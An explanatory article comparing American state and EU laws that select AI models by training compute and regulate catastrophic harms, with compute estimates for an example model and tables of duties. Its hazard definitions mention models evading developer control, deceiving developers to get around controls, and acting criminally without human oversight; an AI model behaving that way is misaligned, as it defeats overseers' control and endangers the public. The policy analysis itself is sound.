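# AI laws that select models by training compute and regulate catastrophic hazards

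## What is a two-stage AI rule?

A two-stage AI rule is a law that selects AI models by how much computing power was used to train them, then bases their developers' duties on a short list of very severe harms. The first stage is the scope test, which determines which models and companies the law covers, and the second is the hazard test, which sets their duties. The listed harms are usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattack, and loss of human control over the model. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American law of this kind. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union had already used the same structure in its AI Act's rules for the largest general models.

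### One model under SB 53

Early in 2026 the company Arcee AI and two partners described a new language model in the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). Suppose Arcee's lawyer wants to know whether SB 53 applies to it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the act, which defines a foundation model as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Trinity Large plainly fits that definition. It is harder to tell whether its training took more than 10^26 operations. This matters because the act's duties apply to developers of "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than that number of operations.

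Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This unit is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures a chip's speed. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full rated speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 such chips would need about a year to reach 10^26 operations, and real chips would take longer because they do not run at full rated speed.

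Nobody has to watch the chips to get a figure, though. For language models of the common kind there is a standard estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. For each token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter (one multiplication and one addition) to make its prediction, and about four more to work out how to correct the parameters, for a total of about six. An example from the European Commission's guidelines, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, fits the formula, with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens coming to 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP.

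Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, but it is a "mixture of experts", a design that sends each token through only a small part of the model, here 13 billion parameters. The formula uses only those 13 billion. With 17 trillion training tokens, the result is 6 × (13 × 10^9) × (17 × 10^12), or about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 1/75 of California's threshold. Using all 400 billion parameters would give a result about thirty times too high.

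SB 53 also counts compute the developer uses on a model after the main training run, including for fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually on a narrower set of data. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run's compute in the usual case, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They would leave fine-tuning out of the count, partly because downstream companies repeatedly fine-tune the same model. The choice doesn't affect Trinity, because even if later training had used as much compute as the main run, SB 53's threshold would still be nearly forty times the total.

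So the lawyer can stop there. SB 53 imposes no duties on Arcee for Trinity Large, and no discovery about the model's abilities would change that.

Now suppose Arcee trains a new model with a hundred times the compute. At 1.3 × 10^26 operations, the new model is a frontier model, and Arcee becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold. The lawyer doesn't need to ask what the company must do until then. Any frontier developer has to publish some basic facts about a new model and report certain accidents. If Arcee and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, Arcee is a "large frontier developer" and has to write, publish and follow a plan for managing "catastrophic risk". The act uses that term for risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from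 a single incident of a listed kind.

### How ability travels without compute

Several common practices complicate the first question because they can carry one model's abilities over to another whose compute count is low or unknown. Trinity Large is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters, run them and change them. A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model gets most of that model's ability for a small fraction of the original cost. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, asks what would happen if Airbnb fine-tuned Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for customer service. SB 53 seems to add the compute from Qwen's original training to Airbnb's own, which might make Airbnb a frontier developer, but checking this would require Qwen's training compute, which Alibaba has not disclosed.

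Distillation means training a smaller "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can perform nearly as well as the teacher while using far less compute of its own. Inference compute is the computing power a model uses when it runs. A developer can often get better answers by letting a finished model work longer on each problem, which adds nothing to the model's training compute.

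### The structure

The logic is simple enough to write down. Let S(m, d) be true when model m and its developer d pass the scope test, and let H be the set of harms that meet the hazard test. Then:

d owes a hazard duty about harm h from model m only if S(m, d) is true and h is in H.

The rule applies only if both conditions hold. If a developer learned during testing that its small model gives excellent help with nerve agents, the rule still wouldn't apply, because that discovery concerns h, and S does not include h. SB 53 ties the stages together more closely by defining catastrophic risk as a risk from a *frontier* model. Under that definition, the risk that a model of Trinity's size would help someone kill a thousand people is not a "catastrophic risk."

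The EU's rules partly address this problem. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine frontier AI frameworks by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that they allow officials to designate smaller models directly. California's act does not include this power.

### What the hazard test is for

A law can use a list of harms for three purposes: to set what a developer must assess, to trigger a safeguard or a ban on release, and to determine which incidents the developer must report. Keeping these purposes apart is useful because a list that works well for one can work badly for another.

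SB 53 relies most on assessment. A large frontier developer must describe how it decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, publish summaries of those assessments when it releases the model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models, by default every three months. The act's list of catastrophic hazards determines what the developer must assess, so if the developer finds that its model discriminates between job applicants, the act does not require it to report that finding.

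A law can also require the developer to add a safeguard, or forbid release, if the assessment finds that the model is dangerous enough. SB 53 does little of this. The developer must explain how it applies safeguards and reviews them before deployment, and must follow its published plan, but the state sets no level of danger above which release is illegal. SB 53's predecessor, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, went further and would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York kept that requirement. In November 2026, Newsom presented recommendations that would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). The legislature would have to act on these recommendations for the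 state to gain this power.

Incident reporting mostly applies after someone has been harmed. A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury. The theft of a frontier model's parameters counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or bodily injury. The main exception, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

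Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, call this a high bar and warn that governments may learn less as a result. They describe reporting as a duty of large developers, but the act requires it of every frontier developer. Their worry seems right, and the problem comes from using one definition for both assessments and reports. Fifty deaths is a sensible threshold for deciding which possibilities to assess, since assessments deal with things that have not happened. But a reporting threshold anywhere near that severity excludes the near misses from which an inspector could learn most. That is awkward for an act that aims to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Trust but Verify*. The November 2026 recommendations would also widen reporting.

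### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

Both stages set thresholds, but on different quantities. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) distinguishes three types. A compute threshold is based on the number of operations used in training, regardless of what the model learned from them. A capability threshold is based on what the model can do, such as give usable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. A risk threshold limits how likely a harm of a given severity may become. For example, a regulator might rule that releasing a model must not raise the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack by more than some fraction of a percentage point.

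Other industries routinely use the last type. Under the American aviation standard, the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable.

Koessler and colleagues argue against choosing the best of the three and dropping the others, because the three are "not substitutes for each other". The reason is that a developer can know some things earlier than others. A developer can estimate compute before training begins, but compute is only an indirect measure of danger. Heim and Koessler explain that more compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. Each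 of these relationships is loose, so the relationship between compute and risk is looser still. A law that banned releases based on compute alone would stop harmless large models and allow dangerous small ones.

Capabilities are a better guide than training compute, but evaluators can measure them properly only once there is a model to test. They also leave out much of what determines harm, such as how many people want to misuse the model and how well society has prepared. Risk covers all of this and is what the public cares about. It would be the ideal basis for decisions, but nobody can yet estimate it reliably. A company that must stay under a risk limit also has a reason to produce low estimates.

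Under this proposal, each threshold has its own function. Compute is an initial filter for closer scrutiny, and capability is the main trigger for safeguards. Risk thresholds are used mostly to help set the capability thresholds. A regulator or company first decides how much risk is tolerable, then models the paths from a capability to the harm, and from those sets the capability level at which safeguards must begin. Without this exercise, the argument goes, companies tend to ask whether a capability *could* cause a disaster and neglect how likely it is, which can make the thresholds too strict.

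SB 53 fully sets only one of the thresholds in this scheme, an ordinary compute threshold of 10^26. Its figure of 50 deaths is only part of a risk threshold. The figure fixes a severity, but the act describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material" and never makes a risk above that level unacceptable. The act leaves each large developer to define its own capability thresholds.

Koessler and colleagues approve of using compute as a first filter, which is reasonable, but the assessment that follows can correct only one of the filter's two kinds of error. It can show that a model above the compute threshold is harmless, though this takes some paperwork. If a dangerous model falls below the threshold, the law doesn't require anyone to assess it, so no later stage catches the mistake. How much this matters depends on how many dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is an empirical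 question.

### Four cells

The table combines the two tests. "Listed harm" here means harm that meets the whole hazard test, including severity, so a cyberattack that does $300 million of damage and injures nobody belongs in the right column.

| | Listed harm | Unlisted harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Above the compute threshold** | Regulated: large developers assess and manage the risk, and all frontier developers report incidents | No hazard duty |
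| **Below the compute threshold** | No duty | No duty |

Only the top-left cell is regulated, with a minor exception for the cell beside it. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report on a new model, with details such as its release date, languages and intended uses, regardless of what harms the model might cause. This report is closer to a product label than to a safety rule. The revenue test also divides the top-left cell, since a frontier developer with revenue below $500 million does not have to write a risk plan.

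Law still applies in the other cells, but it includes no duty to look for a danger and deal with it before anybody gets hurt. Heim and Koessler stress that criminal law and tort law, under which victims sue for damages, should not depend on training compute at all, and that most requirements on AI should not either.

Trinity Large would fall in the bottom-left cell if it ever proved dangerous. SB 53 creates no duty for models in that cell. Under the law, a frontier developer is "encouraged, but not required" to report critical safety incidents involving its smaller foundation models, and this encouragement does not extend to companies that have never trained a frontier model.

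The EU's rule has the same two stages but covers more models and more harms. Its compute threshold is ten times lower, and its list, as CSIS describes it, includes harms such as large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

California's legislators acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk "in the future", and that more legislation may be needed then. They also told the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates each year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. The department can therefore propose changing which models and developers the law covers, but it has no mandate to revisit which risks count as catastrophic.

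## How do the American state laws define the two stages?

SB 53 was California's second attempt at these definitions. The first, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024 with a simpler test of which models it covered and much heavier duties for their developers. New York's legislature also passed a strict law, which the governor then had rewritten, and Illinois later built on the rewritten version. All of these measures use the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations, but nearly all the provisions tied to it have changed.

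### SB 1047

The bill reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) applied to any "covered model", meaning an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing power, at average cloud prices when training began. Heavy fine-tuning of a covered model could produce another covered model. The bill did not require the model to be general, so a model that only forecast the weather would have counted if its training exceeded both thresholds.

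The cost condition would have mattered more over time. Let C be the number of operations and p the price of one operation. A newly trained model passed the scope test if

C > 10^26 and p × C > $100 million

At a price of $1 per 10^18 operations, a model meets both conditions at the same amount of training compute. At lower prices, the cost condition is harder to meet. At half the price, for example, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. The bill would also have raised the $100 million figure each year with inflation. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar figure. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June draft, cited this to reassure critics who thought the bill would come to cover smaller companies.

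The hazard test listed four kinds of "critical harm":

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attacks or gave precise instructions for them;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a model that acted with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it;
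- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

The bill never defined "mass casualties". The last item on its list of harms also left the list open, so the attorney general could have argued that a disaster nobody had foreseen in 2024 belonged on it. The bill excluded harms that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. It also excluded harms to which the model, combined with other software, contributed nothing material, and harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model had not caused or materially enabled.

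Before training a model, a developer had to have protections in place against its theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training and of every copy of the model under the developer's control. It also had to write a safety and security protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and take reasonable care to add safeguards.

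The bill's strongest clause barred developers from releasing a model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also barred them from using such a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance.

The bill set no numerical threshold for "unreasonable". To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. This resembles ordinary negligence law, where courts compare a defendant's conduct with what a careful person would have done. The test would probably have worked best against a company that was clearly more careless than its rivals. If the whole industry were careless, the comparison with other companies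 would have helped the defendant, although the bill made none of these factors decisive.

Each year an independent auditor would have checked the developer's compliance, and a senior executive would have signed a statement of compliance. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model that had only just passed the cost condition. They would have applied only if the violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The attorney general could have sought an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without meeting that condition, so a court could have stopped a dangerous release before anyone got hurt.

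Legislators softened the bill before it reached Governor Newsom. According to the committee's analysis, the June draft called for "reasonable assurance" that a model would not pose an unreasonable risk. The final bill replaced this with a duty of "reasonable care". The draft would also have required a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before release, starting in 2028. The final bill kept the audits but did not make release depend on them. Newsom vetoed it, objecting that a law aimed at the largest models could overlook dangerous smaller ones.

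### Scope and hazards in SB 53

SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The law kept the 10^26 threshold and dropped the cost condition. In place of that condition, legislators required the model to be a foundation model, which excludes the giant weather model, and added a revenue test that separates large frontier developers from the rest.

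SB 53 tests the company's revenue where SB 1047 tested the model's training cost, and the change has some odd effects. SB 1047 would have applied in full to a new company that had raised $2 billion from investors and spent half of it on training, but had sold nothing yet. Under SB 53 that company is a frontier developer but not a large one, because the act considers only gross revenue in the previous calendar year. It therefore doesn't have to write a risk plan. But cheaper computing no longer removes anyone from the law, since a foundation model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if the computing power cost only $20 million.

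The hazard test combines the severity already described with a list of conduct. In the single incident that does the harm, according to the text that AGORA reproduces, the frontier model must do at least one of these things:

- provide "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
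- evade the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's list of harms is closed and omits the "other grave harms" that SB 1047 included. SB 53 also doubles the damage threshold to $1 billion and requires a single incident, whereas SB 1047 could count a series of cyberattacks together. It sets a definite casualty threshold of more than 50 people, which makes the test easier to apply.

The cyberattack clause no longer requires the target to be critical infrastructure, so an attack on a bank or a retailer can count, but the attack must now happen with no meaningful human oversight. If a criminal directs a model through each step of an attack that does $2 billion in damage, the attack falls outside the clause on a plain reading, because the criminal is providing the oversight. SB 1047 would have counted a model's precise instructions to a human attacker if the target was critical infrastructure.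 It's hard to see why human direction should exclude a cyberattack when the weapons clause covers help given to people.

SB 53 excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share value does not count as property damage, so a stock market crash that followed an AI accident would not by itself meet the $1 billion test.

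The act also excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form, as long as the source is not a foundation model. This is stricter than the exclusion in SB 1047, which ruled out only covered models as sources. Under the older wording, a developer could have defended its model's advice on nerve agents by showing that a small public chatbot gave the same advice. SB 53 doesn't allow that defence when the chatbot is a foundation model, as it usually is.

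### What each developer owes under SB 53

The act gives every frontier developer a few duties and adds a longer set for large ones.

| Subject | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Risk planning | No duty | Write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", and review it every year |
| Release of a new model | Publish basic facts, such as intended uses and restrictions | Publish summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
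| Internal use of models | No duty | Send the state summaries of catastrophic risk assessments |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to the state | No extra duty |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | Make no such statement about following the framework |
| Employees who report dangers | Do not silence or punish safety staff, and tell them their rights | Run an anonymous internal reporting channel |
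| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The last row considerably weakens the requirements in the middle column. A frontier developer with revenue of $400 million must report a critical safety incident, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. But an employee responsible for managing the risk of such incidents can sue over retaliation, and a court can order the company to pay the employee's legal fees.

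The employee protections also cover models below the compute threshold. The act's amendments to the state's Labor Code define catastrophic risk as a risk from a *foundation* model, which need not be a frontier model. The act therefore protects an engineer at a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic danger from one of the company's smaller models, even though the company has no duty to assess that model.

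### Developers set their own capability thresholds

The act centres on the frontier AI framework, which must address ten subjects, including the use of outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model parameters, internal governance and the risk that a model used inside the company will get around its controls. The framework must also describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, which leaves the choice of threshold to the company.

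The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) confirms this reading. The committee wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess and manage catastrophic risks. If the word "whether" is accurate, a framework could contain very little and still be lawful.

SB 53 compares each large developer's behaviour with its own framework, so two developers whose models get the same results on a test of biological knowledge can have different duties. For example, one company's framework might require extra safeguards once a model can significantly help an untrained person make a known pathogen, while another's requires them only once a model can help a team of specialists design a new one. If the test shows that both models can help the untrained person but not the specialists, only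 the first company must add safeguards to comply.

A developer may also change its framework without official approval, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. If a new model exceeds one of the framework's thresholds, the developer could apply the safeguards it promised, or it could raise the threshold, explain why and release the model. Releasing the model in breach of the existing framework would be a violation, with a penalty of up to $1 million. If the developer changes the framework first, it risks only the embarrassment or suspicion that the published explanation causes. That risk may deter a developer with cautious customers, but it is much less of a deterrent for one that thinks a competitor is about to overtake it.

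SB 53 does not ban the release of dangerous models. A large developer could conclude that its model poses a catastrophic risk, publish a summary of that conclusion and release the model, if its framework allowed this. The attorney general could sue for a civil penalty if the developer broke its own rules, but the act does not authorize the attorney general to seek an injunction to stop the release. The legislature said it intended to create more transparency, and that collective safety would depend partly on developers taking due care.

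### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

Earlier drafts of SB 53 were stronger. The committee's September 11, 2025 analysis lists changes legislators made "to address opposition concerns".

Several of the amendments changed the scope test. Legislators raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. The Department of Technology can only recommend changes for the legislature to make.

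On the hazard side, legislators merged a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk. They also added the exclusions for public information, federal activity and share prices, and narrowed some kinds of critical safety incident to cases that cause harm.

The duties and penalties shrank too. Legislators deleted an earlier draft's requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they used internally, only to send confidential summaries to the state. The whistleblower protections no longer covered contractors. False statements became lawful if the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable under the circumstances. The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to it.

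The developer Anthropic and a coalition of labour, civil society and AI safety groups supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments, so the positions it listed are weak evidence of what the groups thought of the amended bill.

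### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while California's was still considering SB 53. The version it passed, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), had much in common with SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as any AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, whether or not the model was general-purpose. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or a model's criminal conduct with no meaningful human intervention. Penalties went up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the attorney general could seek injunctions.

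The June text also had a clause on distilled models, which no other measure here contains. A student model counted as a frontier model if its teacher was one and the student's compute cost exceeded $5 million. An earlier New York State Senate print had the clause without the $5 million minimum. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, so the act would have covered distilled models trained with just over one-twentieth of the main threshold of 10^26.

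However, it would have done so for very few companies, because all of the act's duties fell on a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing power for training frontier models. A start-up that had spent only $6 million, on distilling another company's frontier model, would have had no duties, even though the resulting model would have counted as a frontier model. The clause would mostly have applied to the smaller, cheaper models that big developers distil from their own large ones. This would still have been useful, since these developers have the staff to test such models, but it would have done little about small companies copying the abilities of large companies' models.

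Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that legislators would amend it. She objected in her memorandum that the bill imposed "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, and the act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) fairly describes the change as a substantial overhaul, since the amending bill repealed the whole article and replaced it.

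The new article, which the New York State Senate (2026) printed as S. 8828, uses California's definitions of foundation model, frontier model, large frontier developer and catastrophic risk almost word for word. It drops the release ban, the injunctions and the clause on distilled models. A distilled model is now a frontier model only if its own training passes 10^26 operations. The count includes the original training run and any later changes the developer makes to an existing model, with no mention of the compute used to train the teacher model.

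The act still differs from SB 53 in several ways, most of which make it a little stricter. A large developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" the subjects in its framework, while SB 53 requires it to describe how it "approaches" them. Frontier developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Violations after the first can cost up to $3 million each. But the act exempts academic research at accredited colleges and universities in the state, and it lacks SB 53's protections for whistleblowers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that earlier drafts included those protections and outside audits.

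New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it files a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts and pays a share of the office's costs. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the office doesn't judge whether the model is safe. The civil penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

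The office's power to make rules could matter more. It can adopt regulations to implement the act and consider further requirements for reporting and publication. Its authority to order a developer to use a stricter capability threshold is less clear. Another bill in the New York State Senate would direct the office to set minimum standards for the frameworks by July 2028 to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill's sponsors evidently don't think the act already guarantees such standards.

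### Illinois SB 315

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on July 6, 2026, making Illinois the third state with such a law. Illinois went further than California and New York by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

The engrossed Illinois bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds, catastrophic risks and exclusions as California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as sharing one "core regulatory template". Illinois adopted New York's 72-hour reporting period, disclosure statement and maximum penalties, and kept whistleblower protections like California's.

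The duty to have a framework begins on January 1, 2028, and audits begin on the same day or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the results. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer publishes, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. A developer that fails to have an audit can face a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

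The auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the section of the act containing the framework and publication duties, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. This should make it harder for a developer to publish an impressive framework and then ignore it, which an outsider would struggle to detect under SB 53. The audit requirement does not address weak frameworks that developers follow, so in the example of the two developers, the one with the laxer biological threshold could pass without changing anything.

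SB 1047's auditors would have checked compliance with the ban on unreasonably risky releases and with the duties of reasonable care, so they would have had to judge whether the safeguards were adequate. California would also have written binding rules for the audits. Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and on the auditor having access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. How demanding the Illinois audits are will depend heavily on how the first auditors define those standards.

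### The four measures compared

| Measure | Scope test | Hazard list | Severity figure | Strongest duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Any AI model above 10^26 operations and $100 million in compute cost, plus some fine-tuned versions | Weapons of mass destruction; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous criminal conduct; comparable grave harms | Mass casualties; for cyberattacks and autonomous criminal conduct, $500 million in damage is also enough | Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
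| SB 53 (California, in force 2026) | Foundation models above 10^26 operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | Expert-level help with such weapons; cyberattacks or listed crimes without meaningful human oversight; evading control | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in one incident | Publish a framework and follow it |
| RAISE Act as amended (New York, in force 2027) | As in SB 53, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Publish a detailed framework and follow it |
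| SB 315 (Illinois, main duties from 2028) | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | As in SB 53 | Have an independent auditor check compliance every year |

The last column shows the largest change between 2024 and 2026. SB 1047 and the first RAISE Act would both have made it illegal to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk, whatever the developer's own plan allowed. None of the three enacted laws does this. Majorities in both the California and New York legislatures voted for such a ban, but the bans disappeared after Newsom's veto and Hochul's negotiations.

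The scope test became narrower in some ways and broader in others. The laws no longer cover specialised models or, in New York, distilled ones, and they exempt companies with little revenue from most of the duties. But they also no longer exempt a model because its computing power was cheap, and the threshold has stayed at 10^26 while developers have moved towards it and past it. In June 2024 the California committee described the models that SB 1047 would cover as so advanced that they were "not yet known to exist". As training runs have grown, more companies have come within reach of the duties, though the duties themselves have become lighter.

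## How does the EU define the two stages?

The European Union's AI Act has two layers of rules for general-purpose AI models. The lower layer covers all of these models and mostly requires documentation from their providers, the companies that develop them and put them on the EU market. The upper layer covers only the most advanced, called "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and adds safety duties like those in the American laws. The act states these duties in a few lines. Most of the detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote for the European Commission, the EU's executive body, in 2025.

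### The two layers

According to the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 51*, a general-purpose AI model "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can become part of many other products. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* explains that the Commission's guidelines, not the definition, set the lower threshold at 10^23 FLOP. A model above that threshold still doesn't count as general-purpose if it does only one job, such as forecasting the weather or transcribing speech.

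Trinity Large, at about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, is well above the threshold. A provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements. So if Arcee offers the model in the EU, it may have to do paperwork that California doesn't require, but none of it involves testing the model for dangerous abilities.

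The European Commission's *Article 51* places a general-purpose model in the upper layer if it has "high-impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them.

Compute therefore has a different legal role than in SB 53, where the count itself decides whether a foundation model is covered. In the EU, passing 10^25 is strong evidence of the thing that matters, which is capability. A provider can contest the classification, but only exceptionally and, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) notes, with arguments based on the model's capabilities. Leaving such exceptions aside,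 the scope test for a general-purpose model m with training compute C is:

S(m) is true if C > 10^25, or if other evidence shows that m has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates m.

Unlike the American test, the EU test does not depend on the developer d, because the EU has no revenue threshold. A start-up with no sales has the same basic duties as Google, although the Code lets small companies meet some of them more simply.

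The EU also compares models with "the most advanced" ones, but the compute threshold stays fixed as those models improve. Over time, the presumption therefore covers more models that are well behind the leaders.

### Designating models below the threshold

The Commission can use the criteria in Annex XIII of the act to move a general-purpose model into the upper layer, whatever its training compute. According to Prighter's *Annex XIII*, these criteria include the number of parameters, the size or quality of the data set, the training compute (or substitutes for it, such as cost, time or energy use) and the kinds of input and output the model handles. They also include the number of businesses and individuals using the model, which the American scope tests don't consider. A mid-sized model could qualify partly because thousands of companies had built products on it.

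The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts and has held its first meeting, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Under the European Commission's *Article 52*, a provider with new reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months.

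This power won't reach every dangerous small model. The Commission can designate a model only if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, so being dangerous isn't enough. It's unclear whether a small general model that was mediocre at most things but unusually good at helping with nerve agents would qualify. The Commission would also have to find out about the model, and the act doesn't require anyone to look for systemic risks in models of that size.

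Measuring capability directly would make the test less dependent on compute. One study in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, from the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to do this. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes combining a model's results on several benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, into one weighted score:

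w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ ≥ T

Each b is a benchmark result and each w is its weight. The weights come from principal components analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. The regulator chooses a reference model and bases the threshold T on it. The suggested benchmarks cover general knowledge, graduate-level science, hard mathematics and programming. This method fits the act's definition well because it ranks models by general ability, but it would still miss a mediocre model with one dangerous skill. The regulator would also have to keep replacing the benchmarks, because a test on which most models score near the maximum can't distinguish between them.

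### Identifying risks under the Code

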